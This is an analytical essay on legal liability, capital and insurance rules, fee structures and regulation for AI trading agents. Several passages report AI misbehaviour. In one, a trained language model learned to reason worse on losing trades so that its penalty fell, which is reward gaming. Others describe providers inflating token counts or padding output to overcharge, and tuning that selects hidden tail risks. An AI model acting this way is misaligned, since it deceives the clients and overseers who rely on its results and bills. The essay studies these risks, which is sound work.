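Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it costs the developer least. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer adopts it, because complying costs $50 million and staying with the basic programme costs $60 million. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer stays with the basic one, because complying costs $200 million and risking bankruptcy still costs only $60 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both stronger programmes. On these figures, that holds only for the advanced one, at least if the developer cares only about average cost and has nothing beyond the $5 billion to lose.

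The advantage of negligence may also depend on whether care takes effort, as in Shavell's model, or money. If care costs money, some of that money would otherwise have gone to the victims of an accident, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) concludes that strict liability produces more care than negligence in this case. The effect is small when accidents are rare. In the £200 million example, it lowers the capital at which a strictly liable firm starts to take care from £96 million to about £94 million, and negligence still produces more care.

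Negligence has less effect on whether firms deploy an agent, since a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that remain. Ramakrishnan argues that this gap is less serious than it seems, because a court can treat releasing a model with a large residual risk as careless in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court has taken that view of drug companies that market a drug they should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A trading agent would rarely be that harmful, and a court would find it much harder to say that an agent earning £2 million a year needed to earn £3.5 million to justify its risks.

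### Four ways to put more money at stake

Lawmakers can also deal with the shortage of money directly. The main options differ in their effects on the firm's conduct, on victims and on new entrants.

| Remedy | Effect on the firm's conduct | What victims can recover | Barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | More care if firms raise new capital; otherwise it only keeps poorer firms out | Whatever the firm's other losses leave | The whole sum |
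| Posted bond | Same as an equal amount of new capital | The whole bond | The whole sum |
| Parent company's guarantee | More care if the parent can see and direct it | Up to the parent's assets | Low for large groups, high for independent firms |
| Compulsory insurance | Better deployment decisions; more care only if the insurer can observe it | Up to the policy limit, for losses the policy covers | The premium |

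Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions*, studies a state that can observe what each party owns but not how careful it is. Each party's wealth is fixed in his main model, so a minimum asset requirement doesn't change how much care anyone takes. It excludes the poorest parties, who would take the least care and enter most readily, but it also excludes some that should be allowed in. For example, a start-up with £50 million whose agent earns £6 million a year does more good than harm, even if it takes no care.

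The best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm. A firm with £199 million has almost the right incentives, so admitting it costs society almost nothing, while excluding it would lose all the benefit of any worthwhile agent it runs. Shavell notes that the best minimum rises if firms can raise more capital, which trading firms often can. In the £200 million example, a firm that has to increase its capital from £50 million to £150 million starts spending £640,000 a year on care. A firm that has to increase it only to £90 million still spends nothing on care, although it will now run an agent only if it expects to gain at least £1.8 million a year from it. A modest capital requirement may discourage some bad deployments without making any agent safer.

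A bond is money that the firm deposits with a regulator or another third party, which pays it out to victims. It gives the firm the same reason to take care as an equal amount of new capital, but the firm cannot pay it out to shareholders or lose it in the market on the day of the accident, as it could with capital. However, tying up a large sum against a rare event is expensive. If money in the bond earns 3 percentage points less than the firm pays to raise it, a £200 million bond costs £6 million a year, more than twice the £2.44 million of harm expected from a careful firm. Shavell's 1986 article makes a similar objection to minimum asset requirements. A chemical plant might be able to do millions of dollars of damage while its expected damage is only $100,000, and a $2 million minimum would exclude owners willing to pay the $100,000.

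A guarantee makes a parent company pay what its subsidiary cannot. Without one, a group worth billions can run its trading agent through a subsidiary with £50 million and take no care. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party improves care when that party can observe how much care the firm takes, because it will then insist on it. A parent that employs the engineers is better placed to do this than an outside lender, and whatever the lender charges for bearing the risk leaves the firm with less to lose. Lenders and parents may also keep their own capital low to limit their exposure.

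The case for all these remedies is strongest when strangers bear the loss. Shavell thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. That reasoning is hard to apply to retail trading agents, whose users have little idea how likely the agent is to fail. Compensation is a weaker reason for the requirements than it may seem, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver it. A survey Shavell cites found that victims in the American tort system received only 42% of what defendants paid.

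### When insurance restores the incentive to take care

A firm with little capital has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the firm with £50 million took no care and bought cover for the whole £200 million, a fair premium would be £4 million a year. Of this, £3 million would pay for losses the firm would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that parties with assets below a certain level don't buy insurance even if they dislike risk, which is why lawmakers consider making it compulsory.

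Suppose the law requires £200 million of cover and the insurer can see exactly how much care the firm takes. Spending £1.06 million on care lowers the fair premium from £4 million to £2.44 million, so the firm spends it. Care and premium together cost £3.5 million, and the firm runs the agent only if it earns more than that. Insurance has corrected both how much care the firm takes and whether it runs the agent, and the firm has to pay only the premium rather than come up with £200 million. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best minimum-asset rule.

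If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is £4 million whatever the firm does, and the policy pays for every accident. The firm therefore spends nothing on care. Without insurance, a firm with £150 million would have spent £640,000, so insurance raises its yearly risk of an accident from 1.46% to 2%.

Much of this damage is avoidable. According to Shavell, the usual legal rule lets a party count its own assets towards the requirement and insure only the shortfall. The firm with £150 million would then buy about £51 million of cover and would still lose everything it had in an accident. The premium of about £750,000 slightly reduces what the firm has to lose, but its spending on care falls by only about £7,000. The firm with £50 million would take no care even without the requirement, so the requirement only raises the minimum earnings at which it will run an agent, from £1 million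 to £4 million.

Whether insurance or minimum capital works better therefore depends partly on how much care can reduce the risk. In one of Shavell's examples, the chance of a loss of 100 is 10% however careful people are. Two-thirds of them gain 5 from the activity and one-third gain 15, so only the second group should take part. Requiring at least 50 in assets keeps out the people who gain 5, but also anyone poorer who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance at a premium of 10 admits everyone who gains 15 and can afford the premium. In another example, care costs 2.49 and saves a person with assets of 50 an expected 2.50 in liability. An insurance requirement strict enough to keep poorer people out takes part of those assets as a premium. With less left to lose, the person stops taking care, so minimum assets work better. If most of the danger from an AI agent is residual risk, that favours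 insurance, because weakening the incentive to take care then matters less.

An insurer could check some of a trading firm's precautions, for instance by inspecting the limit on order size or watching a test of the switch that stops the agent. Shavell's 1986 article contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with a power company's training of its staff, which an insurer may be unable to judge. Training an AI model resembles training staff in this respect, and an operator's insurer may have no access to the developer. Insurers would therefore tend to lower premiums more for visible controls than for good training.

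The insurer must also estimate the probability of an accident, with little data to use when developers replace their models every few months. If many insured firms run the same model, they may all make claims on the same day. The insurer can avoid these risks by excluding losses caused by AI from its policies. If the law makes cover compulsory, firms then cannot operate legally unless another insurer sells the cover. If cover is voluntary, the effect depends on the firm's capital. A firm with £50 million takes no care with or without insurance, but a firm with £150 million that had been relying on a policy that ignored its conduct would start spending £640,000 on care, although there would be less money for its victims. Shavell considers a deliberate ban on liability insurance as a way to make firms take more care, and notes that the Soviet Union had one, apparently out of concern for deterrence.

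### How regulators set trading firms' capital now

Investment firms already have to hold capital, but current rules are far from these models. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets the requirements for most such firms in Britain. Under the FCA's *MIFIDPRU 4 Own funds requirements* (2021), a firm that trades with its own money must hold the highest of three amounts: £750,000, a quarter of its spending in the previous year after certain deductions, or the total of charges, known as K-factors, for its different activities.

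The capital charge that most closely matches the risk of a runaway trading agent is based on daily trading flow, the value of the trades a firm makes in its own name. The FCA's *MIFIDPRU 4.15 K-DTF requirement* (2021) sets it at 0.1% of average daily trades in shares and other cash instruments, and 0.01% for derivatives. In the FCA's worked example, a firm makes £9,600 million of cash trades over 128 business days, or £75 million a day. The basic charge is £75,000, which the firm holds as capital rather than paying as a fee.

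The firm in the £200 million example starts to take care at £96 million. For this charge alone to reach that amount, a firm would have to make cash trades of £96 billion a day. Firms also hold capital against market movements and other risks, so their totals are higher, but the formula does not take into account the damage that a faulty agent could do to other people.

The charge is also slow to respond. A firm averages its trading over nine months but leaves out the latest three, so an agent switched on in January first affects the calculation in May. Trading under officially declared stressed conditions can reduce the charge. In the FCA's example, £375 million of such trades lowers it from £75,000 to £72,075. The discount presumably encourages firms to keep trading when markets need them, but an AI agent may be least reliable in those conditions.

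The EU's regulation on investment firms uses the same two percentages, under the heading *Capital Requirements*. The EU's banking and securities authorities, EBA and ESMA, acknowledge the formula's weakness in their *Technical Advice in Response to the Commission Call for Advice* (2025). They compare a single trade of €1 billion with a billion trades of one cent each. For cash trades, the first adds €1 million to a day's charge and the second only €10,000, although the firm making a billion trades may be running at least as much risk. This weakness matters for automated trading, where a fault can repeat a small order many times. The authorities still advised keeping the structure for simplicity and adjusting the details through technical standards. When ESMA (2025) announced the advice, it described the wider framework as fit for purpose.

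None of these formulas depends on how well a firm controls its agent. Two firms with the same trading flow face the same charge, even if one has tested its agent in a thousand simulated crashes and the other has done no testing. The spending rule can even slightly penalise a firm for taking care, because a firm that spends £1 million on testers may have to hold another £250,000 of capital.

The British requirement for firms to assess their own risks comes closest to tying capital to the quality of a firm's controls. Under the FCA's *MIFIDPRU 7.6 ICARA process* (2021), a firm must estimate the capital it needs for serious harms that its controls have not removed. It may treat the trading-flow charge as covering ordinary operational problems, but not unusual or particularly severe ones. A firm with a badly controlled agent should therefore hold more capital than the formula requires. Better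 control can reduce the extra amount, but the total can never fall below the formula's requirement.

If the FCA disagrees with the firm's estimate, it can set the amount itself. The FCA's *MIFIDPRU 7.10 Supervisory review and evaluation process* also allows it to require new risk management after a review. This power may often be more useful, and *MIFIDPRU 7.4 Internal capital adequacy and risk assessment (ICARA) process* notes that there may be better ways to deal with a harm than holding more capital.

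This assessment has two weaknesses as a response to AI agents. First, the firm makes the initial estimate, and nobody knows the probability of a rare failure. Second, the FCA's guidance tells firms to consider how a harm would affect their own capital. If the injured investors have no legal claim, as is often the case for purely economic loss under American negligence law, a £200 million loss to them may barely affect the firm's capital, so even an honest estimate could be small.

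A regulator could tie a capital charge directly to how much care a firm takes. Suppose it required an extra £100 million of capital for an agent without tested order limits and £50 million for one with them, and each pound of capital cost the firm 4p a year. Installing the limits would then save the firm £2 million a year, whether or not an accident happened. The charge would work much like an insurance premium and have the same difficulty. The regulator would have to measure how well the firm controls its agent, and firms would have a reason to build agents to pass the regulator's test.

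### Bonds as a condition of access

All these capital rules apply to investment firms, so they do not reach a developer that only sells access to its model. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests a requirement that could reach further. It proposes a certification system for agents that act inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. Providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification, and the paper lists financial transactions among the higher-risk tasks.

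The proposal gives firms a reason to post a bond, because they would gain access in return. A certifier could also check their controls before an accident, which a bond alone does not allow. But Zhang and Xu's model does not determine who should be liable, and they do not say how large the bond should be, so it is unclear whether it would be enough to make firms take more care.

Zhang and Xu warn that strict certification could become a barrier to entry, and that platforms or established providers could capture the process. A large bond would strengthen both objections, because the biggest developers could post it most easily. The requirement also depends on there being a firm to post the bond. If a customer connects a general-purpose model to a brokerage account and writes the instructions herself, the developer can say that it did not build a trading agent, and the customer is unlikely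 to have £200 million.

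## Performance fees and the risks they reward

Damages and capital requirements give a firm a reason to think about accidents. Fees also shape its everyday decisions, including which agent to build and how to tune it. The operator, broker and developer of the same agent may each charge differently, and each method rewards different conduct.

### What each kind of fee rewards

| Fee | Who usually charges it | What raises the firm's income | Conduct it encourages |
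|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly percentage of assets | Operator | More money under management | Attracting deposits and avoiding losses that scare clients away |
| Share of gains | Operator | Large gains, whatever the losses in other years | Taking risk |
| Charge per trade | Broker, sometimes operator | More trades | Frequent trading |
| Subscription | Operator or developer | More subscribers, each costing less to serve | Keeping customers and saving on computing |
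| Charge per token | Developer | More text for the model to process | Longer reasoning and more frequent use |

An asset fee ties the firm only loosely to its clients' results. If the agent makes a client an extra $1 million, a 1.5% asset fee rises by $15,000, while a 20% share of gains rises by $200,000. The asset fee gives the firm less reason to pay for good research, but also less reason to gamble.

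A firm that charges per trade earns fees even when its customers lose money. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents that their laboratory ran. In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and the agents traded about $20 million in 21 days. Each swap cost 2.3%, so the trading generated roughly $460,000 in fees. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

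In the second fleet, users set how often their agents traded, on a scale from one to five. Liquidations, in which the exchange forcibly closes a losing position, made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Agents that chased price trends at the highest setting held about 11% of positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-chasing agents at lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. A firm paid per trade would earn most from the setting that did the most damage. But users chose the settings, most accounts held simulated money, and the fleet lost $217,000 with fees and would have lost $148,000 without them. The figures show a conflict of interest, but not that the firm acted on it.

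Under a subscription, more trading and computing raise the operator's costs but not its income, so the operator has a reason to use a cheaper model. That may be harmless. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded market situations, one model cost $8.25 to run and another $203.61, with no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But the operator would have the same reason to switch if the cheaper model were somewhat worse and customers could not tell.

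If the provider charges per token instead, it has an incentive to report more tokens than the model used. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. If it writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report four and charge double, and the user, who sees only the text, could not prove otherwise. The paper shows that the provider loses this incentive only if the price of each token is proportional to its number of characters.

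That would not stop a provider from making the text itself longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways of doing this and finds that all of them substantially increase the bill while leaving the answers about as useful. Both studies show what a dishonest provider could do, without accusing any particular developer. In Tsoy's model, developers also invest less in safety when they charge per token than when they sell subscriptions.

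### A worthless bet that pays the firm

A share of gains creates the most serious problem. Suppose that an agent managing $100 million can make a bet that gains 11.1% over a year with probability 90% and loses everything otherwise. Its expected gain is

0.9 × 11.1% − 0.1 × 100% = 0

With a 20% performance fee, the firm receives $2.22 million in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Its expected fee is $2 million, or 2% of assets, which is also the clients' expected loss. The bet requires no skill, but the chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a hundred firms each made an independent bet of this kind, about 59 of them could advertise five straight years of 11.1% returns.

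When a bet's potential disaster is rarer, the risk is harder to detect, but the firm earns less in fees. If a fair bet loses everything with probability p each year, the expected annual fee, as a share of assets, is 20% of p. A bet with a 1% chance of disaster each year therefore earns the firm only 0.2% of assets a year on average, but it has a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster.

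If the firm also bears 20% of losses, it pays $20 million with probability 10%, which exactly cancels the expected fee. But it can pay that much only if it has $20 million in capital, or 20% of the assets it manages. With capital of $5 million, it still expects to make $1.5 million a year from the bet.

Less capital may be enough to deter a firm that has a profitable honest strategy. If that strategy reliably gains 5%, it would earn the firm $1 million a year, so the firm prefers it once it stands to lose more than $10 million on the bet. A firm without skill has no such alternative and needs the full $20 million at stake just to be indifferent to the bet.

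In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, Chassang (2011) studies this kind of fee, under which the manager receives a fixed share of gains relative to a default investment and pays the same share of shortfalls. He proves that only this kind of contract guarantees that the manager profits on average exactly when the client does. But he rules it out in practice because managers have limited liability and cannot pay for large shortfalls.

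Clients could ask for a deposit instead. Chassang summarises work by Foster and Young (2010) on gaming performance fees, which describes conditions under which no contract can both reward skilled managers and screen out unskilled ones. A skilled manager can earn high returns on her own savings, so locking them up costs her more than it costs an unskilled manager. A deposit large enough to deter the unskilled manager therefore deters her too. Chassang reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that managers are patient and cannot save privately. Foster and Young's assumption seems closer to the case of trading agents, since an operator with a very good agent could use it to trade the operator's own money.

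The shape of the fee also affects which risks it rewards. Palomino and Prat's best contract was a fixed bonus for beating a threshold, but such a bonus rewards any gamble that lifts the return just above the threshold. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) lets the worker add risk freely. If the worker has limited liability and is indifferent to risk, the best contract then pays a constant share of output. An asset fee charged on the fund's value at the end of the year comes close to such a contract. In the example, a 1.5% fee yields $1.67 million with probability 90% and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.5 million. The firm would earn the same amount by leaving the money in cash, and the bet puts its future fees at risk.

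Another option is a modest fee that rises when the fund beats a market benchmark and falls equally when it trails. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, find that such a fee can steer a fund towards the risk its investors want while preserving nearly all the value of the manager's information. The choice of benchmark matters, and the firm must still be able to absorb a lower fee.

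### When the fee becomes the target for tuning

A human manager who makes the 11.1% bet probably does so knowingly, but software might arrive at it without anyone at the firm realising. This is an inference from how operators tune agents. They commonly try many versions of an agent on past or simulated markets and keep the ones that score best.

Suppose the tuning scores strategies by the fee the firm would have earned. The fee averages 2% of assets for the bet and 1% for the honest 5% strategy, so the tuning selects the bet even if the data represent the danger perfectly. Scoring by clients' returns fixes this, but five years of data still have a 59% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the bet appears to earn 11.1% a year without risk. If the tuning tries ten such bets with independent disasters, at least one will almost certainly look risk-free. Cutting the pay of dishonest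 employees would not prevent this mistake, because no employee has chosen to hide a risk.

Experiments on trained trading systems offer some support for both parts of this argument. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to offset the risk of an option that a trader had sold. They scored the networks on the average of their worst results, and varied how many results counted as the worst.

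When the network was scored only on the worst 5% of outcomes, its trades closely followed delta hedging, the standard method, and it reduced the average loss in those outcomes from 3.22 to 3.10 on an option priced at 3.16. When it was scored on the worst half or more, it largely abandoned hedging. Its positions had a slightly negative correlation with the standard ones, and it made 1.37 more on average but risked extreme losses. Those scores still included losses in full, whereas a performance fee ignores them, so tuning on a fee should encourage more speculation.

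A better score can prevent this speculation. François and colleagues found no speculative pattern when the score focused on the worst 15% of results or a smaller share. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also looked for speculation that exploited blind spots in the risk measure and found none, including when the score was the average of the worst 5% of results.

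The same training method can also teach an agent different attitudes to extreme losses, depending on the price data it learns from. Chen, Cheng and Hull (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent on historical prices and tested it on S&P 500 options from 2018 to 2023. It reduced the average of the worst losses by 3.1% compared with delta hedging, a small gain from a single historical period. The change in policy behind this gain disappeared when they trained the agent on a standard textbook simulation of prices, in which volatility never changes.

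These systems were specialised networks, whereas *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to pick Chinese shares, rewarding it only for their returns relative to the market. Over the following four months, it gained 37.6% in China, compared with 32.6% for the untrained model. In the American market, which it had not seen in training, it gained 12.6%, compared with 16.9% for the untrained model. The trained model also gave far more reasons unsupported by the news it had read. The researchers conclude that it had memorised past winners. Its largest fall in the American market was only slightly worse than the untrained model's, so the experiment shows poor generalisation more clearly than hidden tail risk.

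Sun and colleagues then tried multiplying the return by a score for the quality of the reasoning. On a losing trade, worse reasoning therefore reduced the penalty, and the model learned to reason worse on losing trades. A revised formula that increased the penalty for poor reasoning stopped this. Firms could make a similar mistake with staff by reducing penalties when nobody can reconstruct what went wrong.

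The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns more generally that trained agents can exploit flaws in the simulated market and fail catastrophically outside it. None of these experiments used a firm's fee as the score, so the claim that tuning for the fee would find the 11.1% bet is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

### High-water marks, deferral and clawback

A high-water mark does not reduce the manager's fees from this bet. Each good year sets a new peak and earns a full fee, and after the disaster there is no fund left to recover. The mark can also lead to overpayment when losses are less drastic. In an example adapted from Chassang, two funds each end 30 periods with a total gain of $10 million. One gains $1 million in each of two periods, loses $1 million in the third, and repeats this pattern. The other gains $1 million in each of the first 20 periods and loses $1 million in each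 of the last ten. With a 20% fee, the first manager earns $2.2 million and the second earns $4 million.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, find that the best way for a manager to fake skill is to take on hidden tail risk, in effect by selling insurance against disasters and adding some noise so that investors can't recognise the trade. In their model, a high-water mark prevents this if the fund's size doesn't respond to performance, but it generally fails once good results attract new money. The temptation is also greater when skill is easy to apply to a larger fund. An AI agent may be an extreme case, since an operator can copy it into thousands of new accounts after a good year, at least until its trades become large enough to move prices.

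A clawback can recover fees from further back, but no more than the firm has received. Suppose the clients in the 11.1% example withdraw their gains each year, leaving the fund at $100 million until it fails. Over five years, the firm expects to collect $8.2 million in fees, and it would still expect to keep $6.6 million if it had to return every fee after a disaster within that period. Over ten years, the same clawback would cut its expected income by about 40%, from $13.0 million to $7.7 million, but the bet would remain profitable for the firm.

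Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that eliminates gambling in their model. It postpones payment to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance, because luck influences a record less as time passes. They describe the contract as a theoretical basis for bonus deferral with clawback, though its adjustable dates are an important difference from a fixed waiting period. The wait may be impractical for an AI agent, since the developer might replace the underlying model several times before the record becomes informative.

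Chassang suggests reducing the amount at risk instead. The manager controls only part of the client's money, and the rest stays in the default investment. The manager's part shrinks when fees have outpaced the gains delivered, and grows when the client has missed gains by investing too little. Over many periods, this closely approximates a fee that shares gains and losses at the same rate. One advantage for software is that a broker can adjust the agent's allocation automatically. But the accuracy of the approximation depends on how much can be lost in one period. Over five yearly periods with the whole fund at risk, Chassang's bound allows a manager on a 20% share to be overpaid by as much as 45% of the fund, so it offers no useful protection against the 11.1% bet.

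### American limits on performance fees

American law restricts who can pay a performance fee. White & Case's *SEC raises “qualified client” thresholds for Advisers Act Rule 205-3 performance fee* (2026) explains that the Investment Advisers Act generally prohibits advisers registered with the SEC from charging a share of a client's gains. Rule 205-3 makes an exception for "qualified clients". The thresholds for qualifying rose on 29 June 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Qualified Client Thresholds for Performance-Based Compensation Increase as of June 29, 2026* (2026). A client can now qualify with $1.4 million under the adviser's management, up from $1.1 million, or with a net worth of $2.7 million excluding the main home, up from $2.2 million. Contracts signed before that date can continue under the old thresholds.

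Where the rule applies, it prevents firms from charging performance fees to most retail customers. Eligibility depends on the client's wealth, which is a poor indicator of whether the client could detect a hidden tail risk. It does not depend on the firm's capital or the quality of its agent. The rule also allows other charges, so a firm serving small accounts can still earn more by encouraging frequent trading or heavy use of a model.

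### Paying the people who build and approve agents

A firm's fee affects its trading agent through the staff who design, tune and approve the agent, and their pay can create the same problems as the fee. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show that when workers divide their effort between several tasks and their employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the others. A weaker reward, or even a fixed salary, may then work better.

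An engineer working on a trading agent can spend time improving its returns or looking for ways it could fail. The firm can measure an improvement in returns within months, but if the agent has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, it may take decades to learn whether the search for failures did any good. A large bonus based on returns therefore discourages even an honest engineer from looking for failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports separating the jobs, with one group rewarded partly for returns and another paid a salary to test the agent and decide whether to release it. In a case discussed below, regulators faulted the hedge fund Two Sigma for failing to control the people who alter its models.

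Some pay rules already follow this logic. The FCA's 2022 code for investment firms required them to keep the pay of control staff independent of the business they oversee. Larger firms also had to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of many senior staff and risk-takers for at least three years, and be able to reduce or reclaim those bonuses. But the 11.1% bet would fail within three years only 27% of the time, and a bet with a 1% yearly chance of disaster only 3% of the time. The code could cover a manager who approves a trading agent, but would not automatically cover the engineer who trained it.

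The main American clawback rule for listed companies is narrower. Under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, a company must recover excess incentive pay from its executive officers after it corrects a material error in its accounts. A trading loss that the company reports accurately does not trigger the rule, however recklessly the agent traded. Neither rule generally applies to the developer's engineers who train the general-purpose model.

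## What rules, contracts and firms say about responsibility now

Contracts for AI trading agents put nearly all of the loss on the retail customer. Securities regulation gives the broker some duties that no contract can remove. Neither the contracts nor the regulation places much responsibility on the developer, although only the developer can retrain the model.

### What the customer agrees to

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May, at first only for trading shares. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI model operate other software. A customer pastes the address of Robinhood's server into Claude, ChatGPT or another AI service, logs in to authorise the connection, and then opens and funds a separate account.

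The separate account is the strongest protection, because the agent can trade only with the money in it. Customers also get a phone notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Approval before a trade is a weaker safeguard. Robinhood tells customers that they can review an agent's actions in advance, but also that the agent can trade without approval if they have asked it to. If only the customer's instructions require approval, and Robinhood's own systems don't enforce it, the requirement protects the customer only while the agent follows instructions.

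Approval also becomes impractical as trading gets faster. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. She mentioned kill switches and circuit breakers as alternatives.

Robinhood's disclosures leave all the risk with the customer. Robinhood also requires the customer to monitor the agent and make sure it works as intended, even though it warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

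The developer's contract also leaves most of the loss with the customer. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, less than 0.5% of a $50,000 loss caused by the agent, and would still have to show that OpenAI was liable. In the £200 million example, a firm spent nothing on care until it stood to lose about half of the harm, so liability capped this low gives a developer practically no reason to take more care.

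Anthropic's consumer terms from the same year went further and prohibited customers from relying on its services to buy or sell securities, on the ground that Anthropic is neither a broker nor a registered adviser. While that clause applied, a customer who connected Claude to a brokerage account would have borne any trading losses and also breached the contract.

These caps bind only people who accepted the terms. But other investors whose shares fall because of an agent's mistaken orders usually have no legal claim for a purely financial loss.

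### Duties that a customer cannot sign away

Regulators are not parties to these contracts. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act also voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. A broker can therefore use a contract to make its customer bear the loss on a bad trade, but not to escape its own regulatory duties. In Britain, the FCA's conduct rules similarly forbid investment firms from excluding duties or liabilities that they owe clients under the regulatory system.

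The most important American rule for automated orders is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, and covers their customers' orders as well as their own. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must check it against a credit or capital limit, and reject it if its price or size looks mistaken or it seems to duplicate an earlier order. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer or the developer, apart from a narrow exception for customers who are themselves brokers. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

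This is compatible with Robinhood's statement that it does not supervise outside agents, because the rule concerns orders. A broker can check that an order is not absurdly large without knowing why the agent placed it. But many American retail brokers, including Robinhood, pass most share orders to wholesale trading firms. The duty then falls on whichever firm sends the order to an exchange, and the rule may not cover an order that the wholesaler fills itself.

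Checks on individual orders also miss slower damage. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 account buys and sells 200 times over six months, using the whole account each time and losing 0.2% per round trip to the gap between buying and selling prices. It loses about a third of the money, though no single order looks wrong. The checks are also not designed for many small accounts acting together. If 150,000 agents each sold $1,000 of the same share in one afternoon, perhaps because they ran on the same model and read the same news, the total would be $150 million. The rule also requires limits on the broker's overall exposure, but these mainly protect the broker's finances. Customers who sell shares they already own create little exposure for the broker.

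The EU's rules focus more on how firms build and test their software. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main investment-services directive, and its accompanying technical standards require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems before using them or substantially changing them. The rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides matters such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human intervention. Britain inherited these rules when it left the EU.

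| | US market access rule | EU and UK algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bound | Brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar system | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access |
| Checks on orders | Credit or capital limits, price and size limits, duplicate orders | Price limits, maximum order value and volume, limits on the number of messages |
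| Testing the algorithm | Not required by this rule, though the broker must review its controls | Required before first use and before substantial changes |
| Emergency stop | No specific kill switch | Firm must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once |
| Retail customer's own agent | Covered if a broker sends its orders to an exchange | Probably outside the main duties on an ordinary online brokerage |

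The last row shows a gap in the rules. The EU rules that require testing the agent probably do not apply to someone who connects Claude to a brokerage app. A retail customer is not an investment firm, and EU law does not normally treat online brokerage as direct electronic access unless clients can control the timing of their orders to a fraction of a second. The American rule applies to the orders but does not require testing the agent.

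European standards are demanding for operators that are investment firms. A firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys, and it must know enough about that software to comply. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the operator may have to test the whole agent again. These rules prescribe effort directly instead of relying on what operators have at stake to motivate it, at least for the operators they cover. How much the required testing improves a language model's conduct is a separate question.

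All these rules mainly give regulators grounds to fine a firm or restrict its business, and several brokers have paid fines under them. The market access rule deters firms, but it does not compensate anyone or itself give an injured trader a right to sue.

### When the broker supplies the agent

The broker's position changes if the broker itself offers the agent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Under FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026, those rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and the broker cannot hand that responsibility to a model.

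It is much less clear what the broker has to do in practice. FINRA suggests that firms consider testing their models, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version they used and limiting what agents may do. It also warns that an agent with a badly designed reward function might optimise for something that hurts investors or markets. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, draws on conversations with member firms to report that firms are beginning to explore using agents to execute trades. The post does not change firms' duties.

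This amounts to a negligence standard that nobody has yet spelled out for AI agents. The theory of negligence assumed that firms know how much care a court will demand. If they don't, a cautious firm may do more than necessary, and a less cautious one can hope that storing logs will be enough.

One existing FINRA rule applies to individuals. Employees of member firms who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares must register as securities traders and pass an examination. They can then lose their registration as well as their job. The rule does not cover engineers who train general-purpose models at a developer, even if their work influences the agent's trades more.

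FINRA's guidance covers firms' own use of AI. When a customer brings an agent, the broker can argue that it is merely receiving orders. That argument is much weaker for Robinhood Agents, where the broker's own group is also the operator. Yet Robinhood's disclosures for the product describe only third-party agents, with the same disclaimer of supervision. It is unclear whether Robinhood considers an agent to be third-party if it is assembled inside Robinhood's own app from an OpenAI model. A regulator would probably care more about who set up the agent than about what Robinhood calls it.

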